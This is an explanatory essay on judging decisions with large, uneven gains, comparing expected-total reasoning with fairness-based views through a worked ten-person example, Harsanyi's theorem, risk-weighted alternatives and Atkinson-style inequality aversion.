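# Expected value or fairness: how to judge decisions with large, uneven gains

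## How can the average rise while most people end up worse off?

Many decisions affect a whole group of people, help some more than others, and have uncertain results. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a government distributing vaccines during a pandemic and a planner with a fixed budget for protecting buildings against earthquakes. Welfare economics ranks such decisions by how they affect people's wellbeing, and moral philosophers work on the same problem.

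The usual starting point is expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of 50, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 5. The idea goes back to letters that Pascal and Fermat exchanged in 1654. They wanted a fair way to assess people's hopes, as Peters recounts in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics* (2019), and expected value became a rule of thumb for choosing between gambles only some years later.

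An option with a high expected value can leave most people worse off. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether that counts against it, and an example with ten people illustrates most of their disagreement.

### The ten-person case

Suppose ten people have 10 units of wellbeing each, and a plan would raise one of them to 200 and lower the other nine to 8 each. The winner would gain 190 units and the other nine would lose 18 in total, so the group's total would rise from 100 to 272. The average would rise from 10 to 27.2, even though nine of the ten people would be worse off.

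The average (or mean) is the total divided by the number of people, so it rises whenever the gains add up to more than the losses, however many people lose. One gain of more than 18 outweighs nine losses of 2, and if the winner ended at 29, the average would rise to 10.1. The median is the level in the middle when everyone is ranked from worst off to best off. Under the plan it falls from 10 to 8, whether the winner ends at 29, 200 or a million.

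Figures here are units of wellbeing unless marked as money. We assume that one unit is the same amount of wellbeing for everyone, and that a person's expected wellbeing is the right measure of how good their chances are for them. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, uses both assumptions. They are strong, since no instrument measures wellbeing this way, but they keep disagreements about distribution separate from disagreements about measurement.

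We haven't yet specified who knows what before the plan goes ahead. To do that we need a prospect, which is a table listing each complete way things could turn out (a "state of the world"), its probability, and what each person would get in it. Three different prospects fit, or nearly fit, the description of the plan.

In the **named-winner** version everybody knows from the start that Person 1 will be the winner. There is only one state.

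| Named winner | The only state (100%) | Expected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Persons 2 to 10, each | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 27.2 | 27.2 |

In the **lottery** version, a random draw picks the winner, and all ten people have the same chance. There are ten states, one for each possible winner.

| Lottery | Person 1 wins (10%) | Person 2 wins (10%) | … | Person 10 wins (10%) | Expected wellbeing |
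|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 200 | 8 | … | 8 | 27.2 |
| Person 2 | 8 | 200 | … | 8 | 27.2 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Person 10 | 8 | 8 | … | 200 | 27.2 |
| Average | 27.2 | 27.2 | … | 27.2 | 27.2 |

In the **shared-fate** version all ten people win together or lose together.

| Shared fate | Good state (10%) | Bad state (90%) | Expected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten | 200 | 8 | 27.2 |
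| Average | 200 | 8 | 27.2 |

In both the lottery and the shared-fate version, each person's expected wellbeing is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 8 = 27.2. In all three versions, the expected average is 27.2 and the expected total is 272. That total can be found by adding up the ten people's expected wellbeing, or by adding up their wellbeing in each state and then taking the expected value of those totals. As Fleurbaey points out, the two methods always give the same answer because they add the same entries with the same weights.

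Ranking the options by total or by average also gives the same order here. Every option has ten people, so each average is the total divided by ten. The two measures can disagree only when the options contain different numbers of people. For example, a hundred people at 20 have a larger total than fifty people at 30 (2,000 against 1,500) but a lower average. Fleurbaey keeps the population fixed and includes future generations in it when a decision affects them.

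### What differs between the versions

Each row of a prospect holds one person's chances, and each column holds the whole group's results in one state.

In both the named-winner and lottery versions, every column has one person ending at 200 and nine at 8, but the rows differ. With a named winner, nine people know beforehand that they will lose, since their expected wellbeing falls from 10 to 8. In the lottery, nobody knows beforehand who will lose. Each person's expected wellbeing is 27.2, so each has a reason to welcome the plan for their own sake, even though it is certain that nine of them will end at 8.

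The lottery and the shared-fate version have the same rows but different columns, the reverse of the previous comparison. In both, each person has a 10% chance of 200 and a 90% chance of 8, so someone who could see only their own row could not tell which plan they were in. In the lottery, the outcome is always unequal and the average is always 27.2. Under shared fate, everyone gets the same outcome, with a 10% chance that the average is 200 and a 90% chance that it is 8. With a named winner or a lottery, the actual average therefore rises while most people end up worse off. With shared fate, only the expected average rises, and there is a 90% chance that the actual average falls, along with everybody's wellbeing.

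Economists call a judgement **ex ante** if it rests on people's chances before the uncertainty is resolved, and **ex post** if it rests on the outcomes afterwards. Mongin and Pivato (2018) use this distinction to classify the principles of welfare economics under uncertainty. Equal treatment can be ex ante or ex post. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that Americans with identical incomes, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal income tax, which is equal treatment ex post. The Vietnam draft lottery treated men equally only ex ante, since some had to serve and others did not. Random tax audits, calls for jury service and the ten-person lottery also give equal treatment only ex ante. If the winner of the ten-person lottery were named in advance, treatment would be equal in neither sense.

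The correlation between individual risks is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up when each person's risk is listed separately. In an example from Blanchet and colleagues, a planner can fully protect two of three buildings and leave the third to collapse, or give each building a two-thirds chance of surviving. The expected number of collapses is one in both cases. Under the unequal plan, exactly one building falls, and everybody knows which. Under the equal plan, the number depends on how the failures are correlated. If the buildings fail independently, there is a 30% chance that none falls and a 4% chance that all do. If they stand on the same ground and always fail together, the chance of losing all three is one in three. The planner may have no good estimate of the correlation, which depends on factors such as the soil and the location of the earthquake's epicentre.

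Blanchet and colleagues prove that in a model of this kind, dividing protection more equally always makes the total loss more uncertain, as long as the link is unknown. They build on Ralph Keeney's 1980 result that, for independent risks, a more equal division makes the total loss more widely dispersed. Someone who wants both equal chances for individuals and a predictable result for the group may therefore have to give up some of one to get the other. The ten-person lottery provides both only because its design guarantees exactly one winner.

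### The same pattern without a single winner

The average can rise while most people lose even without a single enormous prize like the one in the ten-person case. This can happen when everyone faces the same modest bet, many people win, and nobody gains at anyone else's expense. In an example from Peters, a player bets money on the toss of a fair coin. Heads increases the player's money by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

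Suppose a large number of people start with $100 each, toss their own coins, and bet everything they have in every round. After one round, half have $150 and half have $60, for a mean of $105. After two rounds, a quarter have $225, a quarter have $36, and the remaining half, with one win and one loss in either order, have $90. The mean has risen again, to $110.25, but three people in four now have less than they started with.

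The reason is that a win and a loss do not cancel out. Since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, each such pair costs a player 10%. A player whose wins and losses balance therefore shrinks by a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%, during the same rounds in which the mean grows by 5%. After 20 rounds:

- the mean is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times the starting amount;
- the median player has ten wins and ten losses and holds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times the starting amount;
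- about 25% of the players are ahead. Eleven wins out of twenty still leave a player 13% down, so it takes twelve.

A few people hold the money that keeps the mean up. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes how, in the same bet, almost everybody ends up with a negligible amount while a small number of exponentially growing fortunes dominate the average. After 20 rounds, the 2% of players with at least fifteen wins already hold about 47% of all the money.

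The gap between the mean and the median grows much wider with more rounds. Collins, in *ergodicity economics a primer*, simulated a compounding bet for 10,000 people over 100 rounds and found a mean of $16,697 and a median of $0.52. The median matches that of Peters's coin with a starting stake of $100. The exact expected value for that coin is about $13,150. Its difference from the simulated mean is unsurprising, because so few players account for the mean that another run could easily produce a very different one.

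The same can happen with investments. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) models wealth that grows at a random rate and finds that the typical investor's growth rate is below the mean rate by half the variance of returns. This formula also roughly fits the coin, where the mean return is 5% a round and half the variance is about 10%, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

### Money and wellbeing

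Whether this bet is bad for people on average depends on how much they benefit from extra money. A player who goes from $100 to $150 gains $50, but that $50 may be worth less to them than the $40 they stood to lose. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people value money for its usefulness, which he took to grow with the logarithm of the amount they have, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. By that measure, the expected change from one toss is about −0.05. Every player's expected wellbeing goes down, and so does the expected total. Someone who cares only about expected wellbeing will then refuse the bet, even if they give no weight to fairness.

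The same reply doesn't work for the ten-person case, because its 200 and 8 are already amounts of wellbeing, and the expected total still rises. An objection to the plan has to be about something else, such as how the wellbeing is distributed or how much risk people bear. For any example with large, uneven gains, it therefore helps to ask what the numbers measure. If they are dollars, part of the unease may come from treating dollars as wellbeing.

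Peters also uses the coin to argue that economists went wrong when they applied expected values to individuals and then used psychology to explain why people turn down bets like this one. In his view, an expected value of this sort describes what happens when many people pool their money and share it, which a single player cannot do. If all the players pooled their money after each round and divided it equally, each would have about 2.65 times the starting amount after 20 rounds. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reject his criticism of their field in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*. People do seem to respond to compounding. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), including Peters, found that 58 participants chose more cautiously when gains and losses multiplied their wealth than when they were added to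 it. But a planner choosing for ten people must also decide whether Person 1's 190 units make up for what the other nine lose, and a rule for maximising the growth of one person's wealth cannot settle that.

### The dispute

Anyone who ranks options by the expected total must accept the plan in all three versions, because 272 is more than 100. They must also be indifferent to whether nine people knew they would lose and whether the whole group won or lost together, unless these differences have further effects that the figures leave out.

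People who find this hard to accept disagree about whether to judge inequality before or after the outcome is known. Fleurbaey describes two camps besides the utilitarians, who maximise the total. One camp cares about inequality in people's expected wellbeing, shown in the last column of the tables. Its members can object to a named winner but not to the lottery, which gives everybody an expected wellbeing of 27.2. The other camp cares about how wellbeing is distributed once the outcome is known. Its members see no difference between the lottery and a named winner, because one person ends up at 200 and nine at 8 either way. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, call this choice the "ex ante/ex post" problem and say it has received far too little attention.

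The shared-fate version is awkward for both camps. Everyone has the same chances and gets the same outcome, so there is no inequality to object to, and each person's expected wellbeing rises. But there is a 90% chance that everyone ends up worse off. Someone who would turn it down needs a reason to be more cautious on behalf of the ten people than their own expected wellbeing would warrant.

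## Why maximise the expected total?

The expected-total rule picks the option with the highest expected total of wellbeing, which is the ten-person plan in all three versions. For a long time, utilitarians offered little defence of adding up people's wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took its summing part for granted. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued for summing from premises about consistency under risk and respect for agreement, none of which refers to adding one person's wellbeing to another's.

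### Being consistent about risk

Two of the premises rely on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. It rests on four axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk set out. For any prospects A, B and C:

- Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C.
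- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

Independence attracts most of the criticism. Under this axiom, someone who prefers the sea to the mountains should also prefer "the sea on heads, home on tails" to "the mountains on heads, home on tails", because the two plans differ only on heads. Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse an otherwise certain improvement, however small the chance of that outcome.

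Anyone whose ranking satisfies all four axioms ranks prospects as if they had given every outcome a number, its utility, and then compared expected utilities. These utilities are found by comparing outcomes with gambles. In the ten-person case, if 8 has utility 0 and 200 has utility 1, the utility of 10 is the probability p at which 10 for certain is exactly as good for a person as a gamble that gives 200 with probability p and 8 otherwise. If expected wellbeing is the right measure of a person's chances, as the tables of the ten-person case assume, p is 2/192, or 1 in 96. The end points of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and changing them doesn't affect the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes.

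### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a planner who ranks prospects on behalf of a fixed group of people. It has three premises:

1. Each person's own ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The planner's ranking satisfies them too.
3. The planner respects unanimity. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

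The third premise is the ex ante Pareto principle, in a form that also covers cases where people are indifferent. Harsanyi meant it to exclude any interest of the state or of culture that isn't also an interest of some individual. Given the three premises, the planner must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

The proof is short for two people. Suppose Ann and Bob are each indifferent between 1 unit for sure and an even chance of 2 or 0. These numbers come from *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A fair coin decides the outcome of each prospect below.

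| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | What each person faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 for sure |
| Together | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | even chance of 2 or 0 |
| Apart | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | even chance of 2 or 0 |

Ann and Bob are each indifferent between all three prospects, so by the third premise the planner must be indifferent too. This holds even though "Apart" always produces inequality and "Together" never does.

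The second premise implies that the value of "Apart" to the planner is the average of the values of its two outcomes, (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the planner doesn't mind who gets the 2, those outcomes are equally good, and each must be exactly as good as (1, 1). So an unequal division of 2 units is no worse than an equal one.

That last step assumed impartiality, which is not among Harsanyi's three premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a general argument that does without it. Let V be the planner's value for an outcome, with V(0, 0) set at zero, and let Ann's utility be a and Bob's b. Compare two coin tosses:

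- heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0);
- heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

Ann has an even chance of a or 0 either way, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. So the planner must value the tosses equally, which means that V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). The planner's value has split into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. When Bob's position is the same throughout, unanimity makes the planner follow Ann's own ranking of gambles, so V(a, 0) is simply a multiplied by some constant. The same holds for Bob. The result is

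V(a, b) = (Ann's weight × a) + (Bob's weight × b).

The argument works only if outcomes such as (a, 0) are available for comparison. Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless because ethical theory can consider merely possible situations.

The premises so far do not determine how much weight each person gets. A planner could set V(2, 0) at 6 and V(0, 2) at 2, so that Ann counts three times as much as Bob. Then (1, 1), "Safe", "Together" and "Apart" are all worth 4, so this planner satisfies every premise. If the third premise covered only cases in which everyone is indifferent, Bob's weight could even be negative, and the planner would count his gains as losses.

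Impartiality removes this freedom. Suppose that wellbeing can be compared between people, and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Then swapping Ann's and Bob's levels must leave the planner's sum unchanged. This is possible only if the sum uses the same scale for both, apart from a constant that cancels out in comparisons, so the weighted sum becomes an unweighted one. The theorem covers only a fixed population, so it doesn't favour the total over the average. A commenter on the forum essay points out that Harsanyi preferred the average when population sizes differ.

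### What the theorem implies for the ten people

In the lottery version, each person's expected wellbeing is 27.2 with the plan and 10 without it. If the figures are correctly measured, all ten people prefer the lottery beforehand, and a planner who refuses it overrides them all. A 1-in-96 chance of 200 would be enough to justify the risk of ending at 8, and the lottery offers 1 in 10. The same argument applies to the shared-fate version, where each person has the same chances of the same outcomes.

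With a named winner there is no unanimity, because nine people know that they will lose. The premises still settle the matter, by a longer route:

1. By impartiality, it makes no difference who wins, so the ten possible outcomes of the lottery are equally good.
2. By independence, a random draw among equally good outcomes is exactly as good as any one of them.
3. The outcome in which Person 1 wins is therefore as good as the lottery, and the lottery is better than leaving everyone at 10.

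This is the strongest argument for the expected-total rule, because it shows opponents which claim they have to give up. Someone who welcomes the lottery but objects to a named winner must reject the first or the second step. Peter Diamond rejected the second in 1967, arguing that a draw can be fairer than picking someone. Someone who also objects to the lottery must say that a plan can be worse even though it is better for each person in advance. Philosophers who hold this view usually reply that people agree to the lottery only because they don't yet know who will lose.

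### The observer who could be anyone

Harsanyi had published a different argument two years earlier. He proposed judging a distribution impartially by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being any of the people in it. The observer satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. They are also sympathetic, meaning that when they imagine being Ann, they take on her tastes and judge her prospects as she would. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the observer's expected utility is then a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, plus constants that cancel out in any comparison.

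In the named-winner version, the observer has a one-in-ten chance of being Person 1 and a nine-in-ten chance of being one of the others. The plan gives them an expected 27.2 instead of a certain 10, so they choose it. The lottery and shared-fate versions give the observer the same gamble, so they see all three versions as alike. Each person's place is equally likely, so no separate principle of equality is needed to set the weights. Harsanyi thought this was an advantage, and in a passage quoted in the forum essay, he claimed to need no additional ethical postulates.

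John Rawls later made the device famous as the veil of ignorance, but drew a different conclusion from it. The people behind his veil are not allowed to use probabilities, and they choose by "maximin", which means making the worst position as good as possible. They would reject the ten-person plan because it leaves the worst-off with 8 units instead of 10. They would reject it even if the nine losers each gave up a hundredth of a unit and the winner gained a million.

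The observer argument is less secure than the aggregation theorem in one respect, because it can rely on a choice that people never faced. In the named-winner version, persons 2 to 10 never had a one-in-ten chance of winning, so the argument can only claim that they would have accepted the plan had they not known who they were. In the lottery version they actually agree to the plan, and the aggregation theorem requires nothing more hypothetical than that agreement.

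### Do the numbers measure wellbeing?

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem describe how people rank gambles, whereas classical utilitarians wanted to add up how well people's lives go. Sen saw no reason why a number that predicts choices between gambles should also measure how well a life goes.

Harsanyi's theorem alone does not establish the expected-total rule, because the utilities it adds up need not equal wellbeing. Suppose the utility of a wellbeing level w is √w, which makes people cautious with their own wellbeing. They still satisfy every axiom, so the theorem applies to them. A planner who adds up their utilities prefers giving Ann and Bob 5 units each (total utility 4.47) to giving one of them 10 and the other nothing (3.16). A planner who adds up wellbeing is indifferent, since both totals are 10.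 The first planner satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises but isn't a utilitarian. This degree of caution wouldn't change the verdict on the ten-person lottery, which would be worth as much to each person as about 15.7 for certain.

The economist John Weymark similarly argued in 1991 that the additive form has no significance of its own. Many different sets of numbers can represent the same ranking of prospects, and the planner's rule is a sum for only some of them. If we replace each person's utility u with 2 to the power u, for example, the sum becomes a product, though every ranking stays the same.

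There are three main replies, and they concede different amounts.

One is to add the missing premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis: one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected wellbeing is at least as great. The figures in the ten-person case are already based on this hypothesis, and if it holds, utility and wellbeing differ only in the choice of zero and unit. But it is not obviously true, because it implies that a decent life for certain is no better than an even chance of a life with twice the wellbeing or one with none. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support. Given impartiality and the rest of Harsanyi's premises, everyone must have the same attitude to risk in wellbeing, and neutrality looks less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution.

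A second reply comes from Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, who take up Sen's complaint that the theorem contains no independent concept of wellbeing. They put one in:

1. Begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of wellbeing. Each person's wellbeing and utility agree on which riskless outcomes are better for that person, but perhaps not on how much better.
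2. Assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to risky prospects in a way that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory and respects people's unanimous attitudes to those prospects.
3. Harsanyi's theorem now applies to the utilitarian too. The same ranking of riskless outcomes must therefore follow both from the sum of wellbeing and from a weighted sum of utilities.
4. If people's wellbeing levels can vary independently of one another, the two sums can agree everywhere only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their wellbeing. Square roots fail, as the comparison of (5, 5) with (10, 0) shows.

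Any planner who satisfies Harsanyi's premises therefore maximises a weighted sum of wellbeing. The weights may be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

The argument depends on the second step. Someone who thinks it reasonable to be cautious with one's own wellbeing will say that a classical utilitarian cannot make that extension, because maximising the sum sometimes means imposing a gamble that each person would rightly refuse. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that no utilitarian would take this view. Their reply answers Sen's claim that the theorem is irrelevant to utilitarianism, but it gives non-utilitarians little reason to become utilitarians.

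Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, questions whether there is an independent quantity of wellbeing that the utilities could fail to measure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report her analogy with boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" has no clear meaning until we decide whether to compare sides, faces or volumes. If "twice the wellbeing" is equally unsettled, we may use gambles to define it, and we could then ask no more of Harsanyi's argument.

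Other ways of settling it also rest on assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many people in one condition would balance one person in another, but that method already adds up benefits across people. They also ask how many years in one state are worth a year in another, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. A method based on the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice gives more weight to people who notice finer differences.

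Greaves's view has a drawback when we apply it to the ten people. If gambles define the units, the lottery is worth 27.2 to each person by definition, and nobody can object that the expected value neglects risk. But everything then depends on whether the figure of 200 is justified. A planner who uses it is claiming that a person at 10 would do well to accept any chance of that outcome better than 1 in 96, with 8 as the alternative, and should not use it without establishing that claim.

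### When people are not expected-utility maximisers

People with curved utilities, as in the square-root example, still obey the four axioms. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may also break one of them. Her *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) describes a rule that can give a possible gain a weight different from its probability. Under this rule, a gamble's value is its worst result, the least the person can get, plus each further gain multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that gain and r is the person's risk function. Expected utility theory is the special case r(p) = p. With r(p) = p², an unlikely gain has a weight much smaller than its probability.

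Her example is a risky job at a start-up company:

| Result | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails | 20% | 1 |
| Moderate success | 50% | 4 |
| Great success | 29% | 6 |
| Amazing success | 1% | 7 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the 4 of a dull but secure job. For someone with r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10, so that person should stay in the secure job.

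Under the same function, the ten-person lottery is worth 8 + 0.1² × 192 = 9.92 to each person, less than the 10 they already have. All ten would now vote against it, so the appeal to unanimity counts against the lottery. The margin is small, since a prize above 208 would change their votes, but the case for the lottery depends on how much weight people may give to bad results.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, work out what remains of Harsanyi's approach when people may rank prospects in any way at all. They keep three weak requirements:

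- two options are equally good if each person faces the same prospect under both;
- when everyone is certain to share the same fate, the planner ranks options as one individual would;
- swapping people's positions makes no difference, even if it happens in only one branch of a lottery.

These requirements determine a single rule, which judges a plan by how good it would be for one individual to face an equal chance of each person's prospect. For the ten-person plan, this combined gamble is a 10% chance of 200 and a 90% chance of 8 in all three versions. The rule therefore treats the three versions alike, as Harsanyi's did, but a cautious individual may now reject all of them.

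A planner who follows this rule can look like an egalitarian. In an example from McCarthy and colleagues, four people have 1 unit each, and a proposed change would move the first two from (1, 1) to (5, 0). With r(p) = p², the change makes things worse, lowering the value from 1 to about 0.81. If the other two people have 0 instead of 1, the same change raises the value from 0.25 to about 0.31. Whether to make the change therefore depends on people it doesn't affect. A defender of the expected total will find that odd, but many egalitarians think it correct, because in the first case the change spoils a perfect equality. At the extreme of caution, the rule becomes Rawls's maximin. McCarthy and colleagues also point out that, in a large population, the best-supported descriptions of how people gamble imply a planner who sometimes favours transfers from the well-off to the even better off, which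 is awkward for anyone who hopes to base equality on real attitudes to risk.

Buchak uses the veil of ignorance to defend such a rule for distributing wellbeing. On her account, the party behind the veil should take the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, and worse-off people's interests therefore count for more. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, finds that this view runs into trouble when the planner is also uncertain about the outcome. With two equally likely results, r(p) = p² gives a weight of ¾ to the worse result and ¼ to the better. Suppose the planner uses the same weights twice, first for the worse-off and better-off person in each state and then for the worse and better state. Cat and Dan face this choice:

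| | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Worth to Cat | Worth to Dan | Worth to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 32 |
| Option D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39 | 29 | 31.5 |

Cat and Dan both prefer D, but the planner chooses C. This choice is hard to justify as caution on their behalf, because D gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of wellbeing, and a better chance of reaching some levels. The planner could instead work out what each option is worth to each person and then weight those figures. Nebel shows that this method sometimes picks an option that is certain to produce a worse distribution.

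McCarthy and colleagues reach a more general result of the same kind. Within their framework, a planner can respect unanimity in every case only if individuals satisfy something very close to the independence axiom, and the planner must then maximise the expected total again. A planner who adopts Buchak's kind of risk aversion can therefore reject the ten-person lottery without overriding anybody, but must violate unanimity in some other case. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, criticises Buchak's argument from Rawls's side, rejecting both the equal chances she gives her parties and her hypothesis about risk.

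Relaxing completeness, which lets people leave some prospects unranked, does less damage to Harsanyi's conclusion. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) let each person have several utility functions and prefer one prospect to another only when all of those functions rank it higher. They also require that if nobody thinks one prospect is at least as good as another, the planner doesn't think so either. Then, provided that everyone's functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way, however we pick one function from each person, some weighted sum of them is among the planner's own utility functions.

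### Does it even out in the long run?

A more familiar defence of expected value is that decisions are repeated. One gamble may turn out badly, but the average result of many independent gambles of similar size tends towards the expected value. People who lose from one decision will gain from another, and a planner who always maximises the expected total will leave nearly everyone better off.

Maximising the expected total can leave almost everyone better off when the choice is repeated. Suppose ten people hold a lottery again and again, each with an equal chance of winning. In each draw the winner gains 190 and everyone else loses 2, and these changes simply add up. After one draw, nine of the ten people are behind. But one win makes up for 95 losses, so after 20 draws only people who have never won are behind. Each person's chance of never having won is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, after 20 draws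 and about 0.5% after 50.

Repetition can also make the lottery acceptable to cautious people. A person with r(p) = p² values one draw at 9.92 and refuses it. Two independent draws together leave that person with 6, 198 or 390, with probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1%. The person values the pair at 6 + 0.19² × 192 + 0.01² × 192 ≈ 12.95 and should accept it. But repetition replaces one unequal result with a series in which most of the inequality disappears, and that series is also acceptable under many rival rules. The argument therefore doesn't favour the expected-total rule in particular.

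It also depends on two conditions that many large decisions don't meet. The first is that the same people must not lose every time. If the same named person won every round, each of the other nine would lose 100 units over 50 rounds, and more rounds would not help them. The second is that the results must not all depend on one uncertain fact. A thousand government decisions based on the same forecast are in effect one gamble, because they can all go wrong together if the forecast is mistaken.

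Gains and losses must also add up rather than multiply. In Peters's coin game, the typical player gets poorer the longer they play, while mean wealth keeps growing. The prize must not be too rare either. Someone who accepts a thousand separate one-in-a-million chances has only about a 0.1% chance of winning even once.

The long-run argument also requires that people survive their losses. The ten start with 10 units each, and five losing draws in a row bring a person down to 0. Each person has a 59% chance of losing all of the first five draws, so if nobody can recover from 0, on average about six of the ten are out before the sixth draw and miss any later gains. The long-run argument therefore doesn't support a decision that can happen only once, or one that ends the series when it goes wrong. For such decisions, the case for maximising the expected total has to come from Harsanyi's premises.

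## How much should a gain count for less when it goes to someone better off?

The expected-total rule counts a unit of wellbeing the same whoever receives it. Many people think a planner should favour the worse off. They may have either of two reasons, and only one conflicts with the rule.

One reason to give less weight to a better-off person's gain is Bernoulli's point that extra money is worth less to someone who already has a lot of it. A planner who maximises total wellbeing already allows for this.

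The other reason is about wellbeing itself. Suppose two gifts would improve two people's lives by the same amount, but one person is much worse off than the other. Some people hold that the worse-off person's improvement matters more. Under the expected-total rule, both improvements count equally.

### Counting the same thing twice

The two reasons are easy to confuse because a curve that flattens as it rises can represent either. Suppose a person's wellbeing is the square root of their money in pounds. Ann has £100, so her wellbeing is 10, and Bob has £400, so his is 20. One more pound adds about 0.05 to Ann's wellbeing and 0.025 to Bob's, so a planner who simply adds up wellbeing will count a pound for Ann as much as two pounds for Bob.

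Suppose the planner asks the public how much more a pound for Ann should count, and people answer "twice as much". The planner takes this as a wish to give priority to the worse off, and so takes the square root of each person's wellbeing before adding up. A pound for Ann now counts about 2.8 times as much as a pound for Bob. But people may have answered "twice as much" only because a pound is more useful to Ann, which the first curve had already allowed for.

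Using two curves is fine if both reasons are sound, but evidence that supports only the first curve can't justify the second. Since the ten-person case is stated in wellbeing, only the second reason can count against the plan.

### A formula for priority

A priority function, φ, converts each person's wellbeing into a number that the planner then adds up. It always rises with wellbeing, but ever more slowly. The most common version comes from Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on income inequality. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, write it for incomes. For a level of wellbeing w it becomes

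φ(w) = w^(1−ε) / (1−ε),

with the natural logarithm of w taking its place when ε = 1. The number ε is the planner's inequality aversion. The slope of φ is 1/w^ε, which is the weight of a small gain to someone at level w. If Bob is twice as well off as Ann, a small gain to him counts as much as the same gain to her when ε = 0, half as much when ε = 1, and a quarter as much when ε = 2.

Sums of φ are hard to interpret, and for ε above 1 they are negative. Economists therefore convert them back into units of wellbeing. The equally distributed equivalent (EDE) of a distribution is the level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as that distribution. If everyone had the EDE, the average of φ would be φ(EDE), so

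φ(EDE) = the average of everyone's φ(w).

Solving for the EDE gives

EDE = (the average of everyone's w^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)).

At ε = 1, the EDE is the geometric mean, which for the named-winner version is (200 × 8⁹)^(1/10) ≈ 11.0. At ε = 2, it is the harmonic mean, 10 / (1/200 + 9/8) ≈ 8.85. Without the plan everyone has 10, so the EDE is 10 for any ε.

| ε | EDE with the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
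| 0 | 27.2 | accept |
| 0.5 | 15.7 | accept |
| 1 | 11.0 | accept |
| about 1.26 | 10.0 | indifferent |
| 2 | 8.85 | reject |
| without limit | approaches 8 | reject |

The gap between the average and the EDE is the most the planner would give up to make everyone equal. Atkinson's index of inequality expresses this gap as a share of the average. At ε = 1 the index is about 0.59, so the planner would accept an average up to about 59% lower in return for perfect equality.

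A moderate ε is therefore compatible with accepting a plan that harms nine people out of ten. At ε = 1, the plan is an improvement if the winner ends above about 75. But when ε is greater than 1, φ has an upper limit, so one person's gain can add only a limited amount, however large it is. Above an ε of about 1.47, no prize is big enough to make up for the nine losses. At ε = 2, even an infinite prize would bring the EDE only to 8.89. Someone who chooses ε = 1 and someone who chooses ε = 2 therefore disagree about whether one person's gain can ever justify these losses.

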